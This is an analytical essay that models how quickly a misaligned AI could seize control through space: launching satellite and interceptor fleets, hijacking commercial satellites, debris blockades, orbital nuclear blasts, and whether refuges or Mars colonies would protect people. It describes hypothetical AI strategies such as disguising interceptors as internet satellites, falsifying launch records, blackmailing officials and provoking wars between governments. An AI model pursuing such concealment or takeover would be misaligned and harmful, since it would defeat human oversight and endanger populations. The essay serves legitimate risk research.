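Most satellites wait months for a place on a rocket, but armed forces have launched prepared satellites much sooner. In a 2021 test, the US Space Force launched a small satellite 21 days after calling for it. In the Victus Nox test in September 2023, Firefly Aerospace launched one 27 hours after the order to launch. The crew had already spent 58 hours moving the satellite to the launch site, testing it, fuelling it and fitting the adapter that connects it to the rocket. The satellite was ready to operate 37 hours after launch.

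Those times add up to about five days, not counting the time to build the rocket and satellite, which the Space Force had ordered about a year earlier. The Space Force planned a harder follow-up mission, Victus Haze, in which one spacecraft would have to approach and inspect another. Rocket Lab and True Anomaly were to supply the spacecraft.

The Earth's rotation causes some of the wait. A launch site usually passes beneath a given orbital plane twice a day, and safety rules may allow a launch on only one of those passes. A rocket that has to enter a particular plane may therefore wait up to a day, however quickly its crew works.

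A country that kept ten rockets ready, each with 25 satellites, could replace 250 satellites within days if it had enough launch pads. After that, it could replace more only at its ordinary launch rate. In a workshop described by Wesson and colleagues, participants thought governments should take charge of rapid replacement and leave scheduled launches to companies. A company loses money on a rocket that it keeps idle in case of war.

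### The time to deploy a constellation

A constellation is a group of satellites that work together. If factories can supply the satellites, the time to launch all of them is

time = satellites / (satellites per launch × launches per year)

Rockets carrying 25 satellites each, launched 150 times a year, would put up 3,750 satellites a year, so launching 10,000 would take 2.7 years. Factories would have to finish about ten satellites a day to keep up.

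SpaceX took longer in practice. It began launching Starlink satellites in large batches in May 2019 and launched its 10,000th in October 2025, almost six and a half years later (Behind the Black, *Two launches so far today, with a third only hours away*, 2025). It launched far fewer rockets in the early years, and many carried other cargo. By October 2025 SpaceX had deorbited many of the older satellites, so fewer than 10,000 were still in orbit.

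Other rockets and launch rates give very different answers:

| Rocket | Satellites per launch | Launches a year | Time for 10,000 satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 9, about its 2026 rate | 25 | 150 | 2.7 years |
| All Chinese launches at the 2025 rate | 18 | 92 | 6.0 years |
| Starship, rate of its last two flights | 26 | 8 | 48 years |
| Starship, as planned | 60 | 365 | 5.5 months |

The Chinese row uses the number of Qianfan internet satellites that a Long March 6A rocket has carried and generously assumes that every Chinese rocket carries as many. The figure of 60 satellites per Starship comes from a plan reported in Huxiu's *星舰第13次试飞将首次搭载20颗真实星链V3卫星* (2026). Flight 14 carried about 52 tonnes, according to Eastmoney's *全球民商火箭位次出炉* (2026), so SpaceX would have to more than double that payload to launch 60 satellites of over two tonnes each.

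Better satellites can save more time than extra launches. According to Huxiu's figures, the new type can send users 1,024 gigabits a second, compared with 96 for the type that Falcon 9 carries. About 940 of the new satellites, which 16 full Starships could launch, could replace the capacity of 10,000 old ones. If capacity was what an AI needed, designing a satellite with ten times as much would help it as much as building ten times as many rockets.

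### A missile shield in orbit

A space-based shield against nuclear missiles needs many satellites, because most of them are on the wrong side of the Earth at any moment. The United States is planning a defence named Golden Dome, which would include interceptors in orbit. An interceptor has its best chance of stopping a missile while the missile's engines are still burning. They burn for about three to five minutes, and detecting the launch and deciding to fire use up part of that time.

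Suppose an interceptor has two minutes left and averages 5 km/s. It can reach a missile up to 600 km away. If interceptors are spread evenly at an altitude of 500 km, the share of them within reach is the area of a disc with a 600 km radius divided by the area of the whole sphere:

πR² / (4πr²) = 600² / (4 × 6,878²) ≈ 1/525

The defender needs about 525 interceptors in orbit for each one within reach. To fire two interceptors at each of ten missiles launched together from one area, it needs about 10,500 in orbit. Launching that many at Falcon 9's rate would take 2.8 years, provided each is light enough, at roughly 700 kg, for 25 to fit on one rocket.

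The number of interceptors needed grows with the size of the attack. Stopping 300 missiles launched together from one region would take about 315,000 interceptors. Putting that many in orbit would take 84 years at Falcon 9's launch rate, or 14 years with one full Starship every day. These numbers would be lower if the interceptors' orbits passed over the likely launch sites more often, or if the enemy's missiles were spread across a large country. The defender could also wait until the warheads were coasting through space. It would then have about 20 minutes to intercept them, and far more interceptors would be within reach, but each missile may have released decoys by then.

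Wesson and colleagues report that Golden Dome cannot fully protect the United States and that its main value would be against limited strikes. They expect Russia and China to respond by making their own retaliation more certain. If an AI were building a shield, its opponents could likewise add missiles or decoys while it was still launching interceptors, or attack before it had finished.

### Replacing satellites after a nuclear explosion

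A defender can begin to replace satellites lost to hackers or missiles as soon as rockets and spares are ready. But a nuclear explosion in low orbit can make the orbit unusable for a while. In 1962 the American Starfish Prime test, about 400 km above the Pacific, left radiation trapped around the Earth that disabled several satellites over the following months.

In *Resilience from Above*, Garretson (2026) writes that an explosion now could ruin nearly every satellite in low orbit within a week to a month. He estimates that the radiation could stay too strong for new satellites for up to about a year and a half. Experimental very-low-frequency radio transmitters might clear the radiation sooner, but he thinks this would still take several months. Wrecked satellites would also threaten the replacements.

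The wait for the radiation to fade comes before the launches, so the two delays add together. If a country waited 18 months and then launched 10,000 replacement satellites at Falcon 9's rate, the whole process would take 4.2 years. Using the transmitters to clear the radiation in six months would cut that to 3.2 years. With a full Starship launched every day, the total would be two years without the transmitters and about one year with them. In both cases, more than half of that time would be spent waiting for the radiation to fade, so building even more rockets would help little.

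Some service could return much earlier. Launching 500 satellites at Falcon 9's rate would take seven weeks, and an army might use them for its most urgent messages. Satellites hardened against radiation could start before the wait was over. Aircraft could also do some of the work, though Garretson notes that they cover less ground and may cost more.

All of this assumes that the launch sites survive. Garretson points out that the United States has only two major ones, which an enemy could attack at the same time. He wants the country to build satellites from lunar and asteroid material, out of reach of an attack on Earth, and thinks this could protect it within a decade. That seems optimistic, since nobody has yet mined an asteroid or built a factory on the Moon. An explosion that destroyed an enemy's satellites in low orbit would also destroy the AI's own, so an AI that depended on them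 would have less reason to set one off than an enemy with few satellites.

### Which of these delays an AI could shorten

Even a very intelligent AI could not change the 95 minutes it takes to orbit the Earth at 500 km, or the 26 months between the departures for Mars that need the least fuel. Travel times are more flexible, because a spacecraft with more fuel can take a faster path, but shortening the trip to Mars by much with chemical rockets takes far more fuel. A better engine would help, but an AI would have to build and test it first.

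Near the Earth, the minimum physical delays are mostly hours or days, and an AI could avoid many of them during a conflict by placing spacecraft beforehand. They would seldom determine how long a takeover took. The deployment table lists times of years because the numbers of rockets, launch pads and satellites are limited, but an AI with factories could build more of all three.

If the launch rate starts at c a year and grows steadily at a rate g, the time needed for L launches is

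t = ln(1 + gL/c) / g

Launching 10,000 satellites at 25 per rocket takes 400 launches. Starting from 150 launches a year, that would take 2.7 years without growth, 1.5 years if the launch rate doubles every year, and 1.1 years if it doubles every six months. Growth saves more time on larger projects. Launching the 315,000 interceptors would take 5.9 years if the rate doubles every year, instead of 84 years without growth. But the last year would include thousands of launches, and factories would have to supply new satellites just as quickly.

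Other governments would see those launches, because a rocket's exhaust is bright enough for warning satellites to detect from geostationary orbit, but they might not know what the rockets carried. An interceptor could resemble an internet satellite from a distance, and an AI running a popular satellite company would have an ordinary reason to launch thousands. An AI could also lose its satellites to a government that misunderstood what they were for. Wesson and colleagues mention a 2020 Chinese study suggesting that Starlink could intercept hundreds of missiles, and they warn that China might look for cheap ways to counter it.

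## Whether satellites or debris could give quick control

Launching a large fleet of satellites takes years, so an AI might look for a quicker option in space. It could hijack satellites already in orbit, which requires no rockets. Or it could try to make low orbit unusable, which sounds easier than filling it with working satellites.

### Hijacking satellites

There were 15,454 active satellites in mid-April 2026, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York. Operators often control many satellites from a few ground stations, so someone who broke into one station could command a large number of them. Operators can update a satellite's software while it is in orbit, but if the weakness is in an old computer or radio, they have to launch a replacement.

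A researcher with a background in space science asked in 2026 how much power an AI could gain this way. The researcher assumed an AI far more capable than people, with access to at least several hundred commercial satellites belonging to 10 to 15 operators. To see what satellites could achieve by themselves, the researcher also assumed that the AI has no robots, human agents, factories or land, can do only small tasks on the internet (such as sending a message or buying shares), and cannot hack well-protected military satellites.

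The researcher distinguishes between disruption, coercion and control. Coercion is lasting leverage over what particular people or governments do, and control is the long-term ability to dictate policy or run a territory or an industry. The researcher concludes that the AI could easily cause disruption and could coerce some people, but would gain control only for a while and in limited areas. A lasting takeover of the world with satellites alone is unlikely.

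In the researcher's scenario, the AI begins by watching the Earth from satellites. Suppose it has 500 of them, each photographing a strip 20 km wide and circling the Earth about 15 times a day. Their daylight passes would cover about 150,000 km of the equator a day, nearly four times its length, so they would photograph a place there about every six hours on average. Clouds would hide it more than half the time. The sharpest commercial images show details 30 cm across, enough to make out a car but not a face. The AI could learn a lot about ports, factories and troop movements, and perhaps make money from it or blackmail a few officials, but it could not follow most people around.

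Next the AI leaks information to influence elections and conflicts. It openly interferes with navigation, broadcasts and communications only at the end. The researcher thinks the AI would do better to stay at the second stage, because open interference would reveal which satellites it controlled.

Interference would also hurt some places much more than others. Satellites carry less than 5% of the world's communications, and the International Telecommunication Union estimates that undersea cables carry about 99% of international data traffic. But ships, remote settlements and some Pacific islands have few alternatives to satellites. When a volcanic eruption broke Tonga's only international cable in January 2022, the main island depended on satellites for about five weeks. An AI that controlled those satellites could have cut off Tonga but would have had much less effect on France.

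### What it would cost to lose GPS

Satellite navigation would probably be the most expensive service to lose. GPS satellites also broadcast the time, which many mobile networks use to keep their base stations synchronized to within a few millionths of a second. The research institute RTI International estimated in 2019 that 30 days without GPS would cost the United States $16 to $45 billion, or $0.5 to $1.5 billion a day. The 2026 analysis uses $1 billion a day and compares it with about $9.6 billion a day for Covid-19.

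That comparison may be too reassuring. A 2023 British government estimate put the cost of seven days without satellite navigation at £7.64 billion, about 15% of what Britain produces in a week. A proportional loss would cost the United States more than $10 billion a day. But the GPS satellites belong to the US Space Force, and the scenario rules out hacking protected military systems, so the AI would have to use commercial satellites to interfere with GPS signals. Most of those satellites weren't built for that, so the AI might never cause a complete outage. Even at $10 billion a day, the damage would be similar to that of the pandemic, which the American government survived.

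Backups would start to reduce the harm from losing GPS within hours to weeks. Large stock exchanges keep atomic clocks. A good rubidium clock cut off from GPS stays accurate to a millionth of a second for about three days. A caesium clock drifts by only 1.2 billionths of a second a day, so after eight months its error is less than a third of a millionth of a second. Mobile networks are less well prepared. American aviation authorities have kept 589 radio beacons so that aircraft can navigate and land without GPS, although they have closed 212 others. Airlines already keep flying despite GPS interference that affects more than 1,500 flights a day, mostly near wars.

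Meanwhile the AI's position would weaken. Operators could trace the false commands to particular ground stations and shut those down. Governments could jam the satellites, and the United States, China, Russia and India have each shown that they can shoot one down. People could repair or replace their equipment on the ground, but an AI without rockets or factories could not replace the satellites it lost.

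The analysis is less informative about an AI that can also attack other targets. An AI that can hack hundreds of satellites could presumably also hack phone companies and power grids, and a week without GPS would be much worse if phones and electricity also failed that week. The researcher agrees that satellites would be most useful for supporting other attacks. But the speed of a takeover would then depend on those other attacks.

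### How debris could block a rocket

An AI could instead try to keep others out of space. In Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a rough research note, Fin Moorhouse asks whether someone could put so much debris into low orbit that rockets could no longer pass through. Low orbit already contains about 100 million pieces of debris between 1 mm and 1 cm across, which are too small to track but can move fast enough to wreck a spacecraft.

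A rocket climbing through debris sweeps out a tube of space with volume σvT, where σ is the rocket's cross-sectional area, v is its speed relative to the debris, and T is the time it spends among the debris. If each cubic metre contains an average of n fragments that would destroy the rocket, the expected number of fatal hits is nσvT.

To find the chance of at least one hit, divide the tube into a very large number N of equal pieces. Each piece contains a fragment with probability nσvT/N, so all of them are empty with probability (1 − nσvT/N)^N. As N grows, this approaches exp(−nσvT). The chance of losing the rocket is therefore

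P = 1 − exp(−nσvT)

Moorhouse estimates today's risk to rockets from how often debris destroys satellites. A satellite with an area of 1 m² that cannot dodge suffers a fatal hit about once in 1,000 to 10,000 years, which makes nv about 10⁻¹¹ hits per square metre per second. A rocket with an area of 100 m² that takes 500 seconds to climb through the debris has an expected 10⁻¹¹ × 100 × 500 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ hits, or about one lost rocket in two million launches. The risk is so low because the rocket is exposed to debris for only minutes, rather than the years a satellite spends in orbit.

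Debris could also multiply without anyone intending it, since every collision makes fragments that can cause more collisions. Engineers call the runaway version of this Kessler syndrome. In Moorhouse's simple model, the number of objects N changes at the rate

dN/dt = L − λN + βN²

Here L is the number of objects launched each year, λ is the share of the N objects in orbit that fall or are cleared away each year, and βN² is the number that collisions add each year. The last term is a square because doubling the number of objects quadruples the chances of a collision. If L is 3,000, λ is 5% and β is one in a million, a population of 20,000 objects doubles in about eight years and grows tenfold in about 29. If λ is 12% instead, the population levels off at around 35,000.

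An AI trying to take control quickly could not use a process this slow, and rockets could still get out afterwards. In a very pessimistic case, Moorhouse assumes that space becomes 500,000 times as dangerous as it is now, which gives 0.25 expected fatal hits per launch. Each rocket would then have an e^(−0.25), or 78%, chance of getting through. (The note prints e^(−1), which would be 37%.) Getting one rocket through would take 1.28 launches on average.

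### How much debris a blockade would take

A deliberate attack could be much worse, because the attacker would choose the size of the fragments. Moorhouse considers grains about 1 mm across, each weighing about a milligram, so that a kilogram contains a million of them. He spreads them evenly through a shell 1,000 km deep, which has a volume of about 6 × 10²⁰ m³. M kilograms of debris would therefore give

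n = M / (6 × 10¹⁴)

grains per cubic metre.

The note concludes that about 6,000 tonnes of debris, or 40 flights of a Starship carrying 150 tonnes, would cause 10 expected hits per launch. Two slips affect this result. The formula gives M in kilograms, and the answer, 5.9 × 10⁷ kg, is 59,000 tonnes. The other slip makes the attack look harder than it is. The calculation uses the 1,000 km that the rocket travels as the length of the tube, but the debris crosses the rocket's path at about 10 km/s, so over 500 seconds the length should be 5,000 km. With both corrections, 10 expected hits take about 12,000 tonnes, or 80 flights:

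| Expected fatal hits per launch | Chance of getting through | Debris in orbit | Starship flights at 150 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 1,200 tonnes | 8 |
| 3 | 5% | 3,600 tonnes | 24 |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 12,000 tonnes | 80 |
| 100 | practically none | 120,000 tonnes | 800 |

If each rocket were hit 10 times on average, other countries would need about 15,000 launches for an even chance of getting one through. At roughly $1,000 per kilogram, putting 12,000 tonnes into orbit would cost $12 billion, which many governments and some companies could afford. But 12,000 tonnes is more than four times the mass of all the spacecraft launched in 2025, and Starship would have to fly every day to deliver it within three months.

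These masses also assume that every grain destroys whatever it hits. Moorhouse compares the amount of debris in orbit with the number of satellites it has disabled, and estimates that only one in 100 to one in 10,000 fragments larger than 1 mm would be fatal. Grains chosen to do damage might be fatal more often, but he still expects a real attack to need perhaps 10 to 1,000 times as much material as his worst case. Even ten times as much would take 800 flights for 10 expected hits, or more than two years of daily launches.

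### Shields, falling debris and secrecy

Other countries could protect their rockets from debris with Whipple shields, which engineers already put on spacecraft such as the International Space Station. The shield's thin outer sheet shatters a fragment, and the pieces spread out before they hit a thicker wall, which stops them.

Moorhouse calculates how thick the wall would have to be to stop a 1 cm piece of aluminium arriving at 10 km/s, with about as much energy as 24 grams of TNT. Without the outer sheet, the wall would have to be 4.6 cm thick and would add about 75 tonnes to a Falcon 9, which weighs about 30 tonnes without fuel. With a sheet 20 cm in front, about 0.8 cm is enough, which adds roughly 13 tonnes. (The note gives 0.66 cm, because its last step leaves out the fragment's mass.)

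The grains in the deliberate attack are much smaller. About 4 mm of aluminium would stop a 1 mm grain, by the formula for a single wall, and the walls of a rocket's fuel tanks are already about 5 mm thick. Larger grains could get through, but a tonne of debris contains an eighth as many grains if their diameter is doubled. Engines and other exposed parts would still need protection. If a shield made 99% of hits harmless, the attacker would have to launch 100 times as much debris to keep the blockade equally effective.

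The debris would also keep falling. The thin air at these heights slows small objects most, and at 500 km fragments of 1 to 5 mm come down within days to months. If the grains stayed up for three months on average, one full Starship a day could never keep more than about 13,700 tonnes in orbit, because at that point as much would fall each day as the rocket brought up. Building up 12,000 tonnes would take six months instead of 80 days, and the flights would have to continue to replace what fell. Debris lasts much longer in higher orbits, but carrying it there takes more fuel. The attacker's later rockets would also have to fly into the debris from the earlier ones.

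Dozens of such flights would be hard to hide. Launch companies inspect what they carry, and Moorhouse thinks the attacker would have to be, or work with, a government or a large launch company. An AI that ran such a company's computers could falsify the records, but workers would still notice themselves loading grit into one rocket after another. Satellites would begin to fail after the first releases, and other governments could then bomb the launch sites, which are large and easy to find.

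Launching debris from the Moon would be harder to stop, and escaping the Moon's gravity takes less than a tenth of the energy needed to reach low orbit from the ground. But the debris would arrive too fast to stay in low orbit. A spacecraft could slow itself by dipping into the upper atmosphere 10 to 20 times, which Moorhouse estimates would take three to six months. Loose sand could not steer, so most of it would miss or burn up. If steerable spacecraft carried the sand, the attack would again be limited by how many the attacker could build and fly. Somebody would also have to build a lunar base first.

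### What a blockade would achieve

Even a complete blockade of space would give an AI no control over anyone on the ground. Moorhouse worries mainly about someone who first sets up a self-sufficient base beyond the Earth and then uses debris to stop others from following. Other countries would probably unite against the attacker, and he sees no clear reason why an attacker strong enough to defeat them all would need the debris.

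A debris cloud would not do much to stop nuclear missiles either. If a warhead has an area of 1 m², spends 20 minutes in the cloud and meets the grains at about the same speed as a rocket does, it would sweep out about one-fortieth of the volume that the rocket does. In a cloud that caused an average of 10 hits on a rocket, the warhead would take an average of about 0.24. Nearly four in five warheads would get through without being hit, and heat shields might protect some of the others.

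Satellites would be much easier targets for debris than rockets. A satellite with an area of 1 m² meets more than 600 times as much debris in a year as a large rocket does on its way up, so a cloud far too thin to stop rockets could still make low orbit useless. Operators might still be able to use a few large, armoured satellites in very low orbits, which small debris leaves quickly, but these satellites would need regular boosts to stay up.

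### A nuclear explosion in orbit

A single nuclear missile could disable more satellites, more quickly, than dozens of rockets full of sand. *The Effects of High-Altitude Nuclear Explosions on Non-Military Satellites* (Snyder, Putney and colleagues, 2025) reviews the public research on an explosion 400 km up. X-rays carry most of the energy, and the air at that height is too thin to absorb them, so they reach every satellite in view. A weapon of 110 kilotons or more would endanger up to about 20% of the satellites in low orbit at once. A larger weapon would expose the same satellites to more radiation, but the Earth would still shield the rest.

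Geometry gives a similar share. A satellite at 550 km is in view of the explosion only if the two are within about 43 degrees of each other, measured from the Earth's centre. That region covers 13% of the sphere at that altitude. For satellites at 1,200 km, the share is about 20%.

The explosion also releases fast electrons, which the Earth's magnetic field traps. They bounce between north and south at nearly the speed of light while drifting eastward, and within hours they form a shell around the planet. A satellite whose orbit crosses the shell receives more radiation on every pass. Snyder and colleagues expect this to endanger another large fraction of low satellites for months and potentially years, and Garretson estimates up to a year and a half.

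The estimates are vague partly because the damage depends on where the electrons collect, which orbits the satellites use and how well their makers protected them. Most of the measurements come from tests between 1958 and 1962. *Collateral Damage to Satellites from an EMP Attack* (Conrad, Gurtman and colleagues, 2010) warns that parts of the physics are "imprecisely known". Satellite makers could add some protection against X-rays and electrons, but Snyder and colleagues do not think adding enough would be commercially practical, and no practical shield stops the neutrons and gamma rays.

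Snyder and colleagues find that a nuclear explosion in low orbit would not significantly affect satellites in geostationary orbit, where America's main missile-warning satellites are. An AI that set off such an explosion would therefore probably not stop the United States from seeing a missile attack and retaliating. John Plumb, then the Pentagon's assistant secretary for space policy, described the danger more broadly. Aerospace America quotes him as telling Congress in 2024 that a nuclear weapon in orbit "could pose a threat to all satellites".

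An explosion at 30 km would do less harm in orbit, although a large one could still expose some satellites to trapped electrons for weeks or perhaps months. Its main effect would be an electromagnetic pulse on the ground below. According to CSIS's *High-Altitude Nuclear Explosions*, such a pulse could shut down power plants, mobile phone masts and electronic devices. An AI would have to avoid setting off an explosion above its own data centres.

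### Using the time before satellites return

An AI with access to a nuclear missile could begin disabling satellites within minutes, and people might not be able to replace them for a year or more. During that time, armies would have less accurate information and slower communications, but they would still have their weapons, cables, aircraft and geostationary satellites. To gain decisive control before those armies recovered, the AI would have to defeat them on the ground with forces that already existed.

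Moorhouse expects that governments would also be more tempted to strike first if they lost the low-orbit satellites they use to watch missiles and check arms agreements. An AI could try to start a war between its opponents this way, and the war might begin within hours, but the AI could not be sure who would win.

To control people through space, an AI would need its own working satellites and a way to protect them. A nuclear explosion or a debris cloud would delay both, possibly by more than a year.

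## Whether spreading out protects people

If people keep something vital in many places, far enough apart that no single attack reaches them all, an attacker has to succeed in every place. Armies and companies already use this approach, called dispersed redundancy, for command posts, satellites and data centres. Some people want to protect humanity in the same way, with refuges on remote islands or a settlement on Mars. The protection is much weaker if all the places share a flaw that a misaligned AI can find.

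### The arithmetic of spare copies

Suppose people have n refuges and an attack destroys each one with probability q. If the outcomes are independent, the attack destroys all of them with probability qⁿ, so the chance that at least one survives is

P = 1 − qⁿ

If each of 20 refuges has a 90% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

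Now suppose a single cause could destroy every refuge at once, such as a flaw in the software that controls their air supply. If this common-cause failure has probability c, then

P = (1 − c) × (1 − qⁿ)

With c = 0.5, the chance for 20 refuges falls to 44%, and no number of extra refuges can raise it above 50%. The table uses q = 0.9 throughout:

| Refuges | No common cause | c = 0.1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
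| 5 | 41% | 37% | 20% |
| 20 | 88% | 79% | 44% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 90% | 50% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 90% | 50% |

If c is 0.5, going from 20 refuges to 100 adds about six percentage points. Keeping 20 refuges and cutting c to 0.1 adds 35. Beyond a few dozen refuges, giving them separate software, suppliers and stores helps much more than adding others like them.

The formula describes one attack, and an AI might be able to repeat it. After a second attack of the same strength, each refuge would have a 1% chance of having survived, and the chance that at least one of the 20 had survived would be 18%. A third attack would reduce the chance of any surviving to 2%. Refuges therefore protect people better against an attacker that runs out of weapons or electricity than against one that can keep searching for them.

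### Why it is hard to kill everyone

RAND's 2025 study of extinction risk from AI relies heavily on how scattered people are. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the study, writes in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American) that his team tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. The team examined only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try.

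The team judged nuclear weapons the least likely method. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads, it expected some people to survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.

Disease was harder to dismiss, and the team could neither show that it was likely to cause extinction nor rule it out. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it infected. The AI would then have to reach the communities that had shut themselves off. According to The Sociable, the report suggests that an AI might combine methods, for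 example by firing nuclear missiles at the population centres that survived a pandemic. It also warns that a small, impoverished population might not survive the next natural disaster.

Distance gives no protection in the third scenario, in which an AI secretly has factories make a few hundred million tonnes of greenhouse gases far stronger than carbon dioxide. The heat would reach every island and bunker, so they would all fail from the same cause. Industry now makes these gases in far smaller amounts, so the AI would first need many more chemical plants, and building them would give people time to notice.

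The study is much less informative about control. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 8,000 of the Netherlands' nine million inhabitants, and the Dutch army surrendered within a day. The rest of the population was spread across the country and lived under occupation for up to five years. An AI that could frighten governments into surrender would not have to find everyone to take control, and it could decide later what to do with the survivors.

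### Islands, submarines and bunkers

Most research on refuges is about pandemics and nuclear winter. *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* uses 14 international indices to score island nations from 0 to 1 on how well they could preserve a technological civilisation through a catastrophic pandemic. Australia scores highest at 0.71, followed by New Zealand at 0.64 and Iceland at 0.58. Islands also did relatively well against Covid-19.

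Nick Wilson of the University of Otago told The Irish Times' *Australia and New Zealand ‘best placed to survive nuclear apocalypse’* (2023) that New Zealanders would have enough to eat in a nuclear winter even if harvests fell by 61%, because the country normally exports several times the food it needs. But the country no longer refines fuel, and its farms depend on imported diesel, pesticides and machinery. Boyd and Wilson warn that a collapse of world trade could cause even Australia and New Zealand to lose much of their industry. They want both countries to make sure that transport, energy and manufacturing could continue without imports.

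Islands are better protected against an AI's pathogens than against the AI itself. An island can close its ports to keep out a disease, but its banks, phones and power stations would still run the same software as everyone else's. If it cut its cables too, it would lose the trade that keeps its industry going.

Submarines are easier to hide. A nuclear-powered one makes its own oxygen and fresh water, and food usually limits a patrol to about three months. Alexey Turchin and Brian Patrick Green proposed in 2017 that navies could adapt existing submarines as refuges, which would be quicker than building new shelters. An American missile submarine carries about 155 people, so 20 crews would total roughly 3,000, close to Vermeer's "few thousand". But most of them would be men, and the boats would eventually need a port with spare parts.

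A bunker can hold more food than a submarine, but it can't move. An attacker who knows where it is can block the air intakes or wait outside.

Storing food in shelters makes sense if the danger will pass. Pandemics usually subside within a few years, and the worst of a nuclear winter might last about a decade, but an AI with decisive control would still be there when people left their shelters.

### Whether survivors could take control back

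The Dutch government escaped to London in 1940 and kept control of a large merchant fleet, which it put at the Allies' service. It returned in 1945, after Allied armies had driven the Germans out. The government and fleet beyond Germany's reach were useful because strong allies were still fighting. If an AI had already defeated or subdued every major power, people on a remote island would have no such allies to join.

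Missile submarines are among the few refuges whose occupants could threaten an AI. A single submarine could destroy dozens of data centres or power stations. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister telling the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The commander would still need to know that the enemy was an AI and which buildings it was using, and the AI might have faked the news or the orders. The threat would be most useful early on, while the AI depended on a small number of large sites.

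People could also resist by refusing to do work the AI needs, at least until it had enough robots. The power engineers and chip technicians who could do this live near power stations and factories. If they fled to remote valleys, they would be safer from an epidemic but could no longer switch anything off. Spreading out may therefore help people survive an attack but make it harder for them to prevent a takeover.

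Spreading out the means of resistance avoids some of this conflict. Local crews could keep manual switches, spare transformers and radios that do not rely on the internet, and a region could practise running its own grid. An AI would then have to defeat hundreds of crews instead of one control room. The arithmetic for refuges applies to these crews too, so giving them all the same control software would be a mistake.

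### Mars by rocket and by radio

In 2012 Elon Musk showed Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, around his rocket factory. *The Control Key* reports that Hassabis recalled Musk saying he wanted to reach Mars partly to preserve human consciousness if war, an asteroid or a collapse of civilisation struck the Earth. According to Gizmodo's retelling of a New York Times account, Hassabis answered that this would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people to Mars and destroy them there. Musk was reportedly speechless. Business Insider reports that he invested in DeepMind soon afterwards to learn more about the technology.

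A physical attack from Earth would take months to reach Mars, but a radio signal takes 3 to 22 minutes, depending on the planets' positions. A persuasive message, a forged order or a small piece of malware could therefore arrive within half an hour.

A whole AI system would take longer to send, because data links across the solar system are slow. In 2024 NASA's Psyche spacecraft used a laser to send data at 25 megabits per second from 226 million km away. At that speed, a one-terabyte AI model would take almost four days to transmit. If the colony already ran copies of the same AI, as seems likely, the AI would only need to send them a signal to act.

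The astronomer Michael Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, recommends settling other planets to protect against AI. If one settlement fell to a misaligned AI, others might survive and learn from the mistake. People could also use remote outposts to test advanced AI without putting everyone at risk. But he expects superintelligence to come first. It might arrive within a few decades, while a self-sustaining society on several planets could take many decades or even centuries to build.

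Garrett suggests that this mismatch might explain why astronomers have found no signs of alien civilisations. If AI typically destroys a civilisation 100 to 200 years after it begins to use radio, his optimistic version of the Drake equation gives only one or two such civilisations in the galaxy at a time. However, he takes that lifespan from his own scenario, so the lack of signs is consistent with his idea but only weak evidence for it.

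It is also unclear why the AI itself would stay on its home planet. Garrett writes that machines would be especially well suited to space. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) replies that it is hard to explain why a civilisation with AI and autonomous industry would not send out at least a few quiet probes. An AI that could send such probes could also reach Mars.

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts misaligned AI among the risks that are almost completely correlated between planets. On his view, c is close to 1, and a second planet hardly helps. If there were ten settlements, some might escape this correlation by cutting off all contact with Earth, perhaps because isolation was their reason for leaving. But an AI able to defeat everyone on Earth could probably send a weapon after them, and people in pressurised buildings are much easier to kill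 than people on Earth. Even Pluto is less than ten years away for a fast probe. The settlers' best hope might be that the AI had no reason to attack them.

### What a colony would need from Earth

Settlers beyond Earth would depend on supplies from Earth for a long time. Turyshev (2026) estimates in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* that a settlement of 1,000 people growing by 1% a year would need about 1.8 tonnes of new equipment per person each year, or 3,900 tonnes in total for each 26-month launch cycle. Making this equipment on site would raise the settlement's average electricity use from 11.8 to 19.5 megawatts.

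If the settlement missed one delivery, it would go 52 months between arrivals. Food, medicines, fuel and machinery would all have to last that long. Running out of any one essential item could end the settlement.

Existing equipment makes far too little oxygen to support 1,000 people on Mars. They would breathe about 35 kg an hour, while the MOXIE experiment, which made oxygen from the Martian atmosphere, peaked at 12 grams an hour. Recycling 98% of the oxygen would cut the need for new oxygen to about 0.7 kg an hour, still nearly 60 times MOXIE's best rate. Turyshev considers recoverable habitats and pilot plants realistic in 10 to 20 years and expects broad industry to take several decades. He gives no date for an independent population, partly because nobody knows whether people can have healthy children in Martian gravity.

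A refuge protects people only if it is ready before disaster strikes. Turyshev illustrates this with a 1% risk, spread evenly over a century, that everyone on Earth dies. Suppose a colony became independent after 30 years and then had a 90% chance of surviving such a disaster. It would reduce the risk of losing everyone by 0.63 percentage points, compared with 0.90 if it had been ready from the start. If the danger from AI falls mostly within the next 20 years, the same colony would provide almost no protection against it.

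A colony would also have to protect people better than the same effort spent on Earth. In another of Turyshev's examples, a colony would save humanity in 90% of catastrophes and shelters on Earth would do so in 50%. If the colony's extra cost were a thousandth of the value placed on saving humanity, building it would be worthwhile only when the chance of a catastrophe exceeded 0.25%. If the colony worked in only 60% of catastrophes, that threshold would rise to 1%. Against a misaligned AI, the colony could easily be less likely to work than the shelters, because software would control its air.

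As a partial remedy, Turyshev suggests giving such systems several different means of control and independent mechanisms that return them to a safe state. This would lower c, and doing the same for power stations on Earth would be much cheaper.

### Whether two planets would attack each other

Some people fear that settling Mars would create a new danger. They argue that slow communication would cause the societies on Earth and Mars to drift apart until neither knew what weapons the other had. Each could destroy the other without warning, so each would be tempted to strike first.

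A 22-minute delay is a weak reason to expect more mistrust between planets than between countries on Earth. News of public inventions would reach the other planet almost at once, and a spy's report would arrive only 22 minutes later than it would on Earth. Countries on Earth already distrust each other enough to go to war, even though their messages arrive in a fraction of a second.

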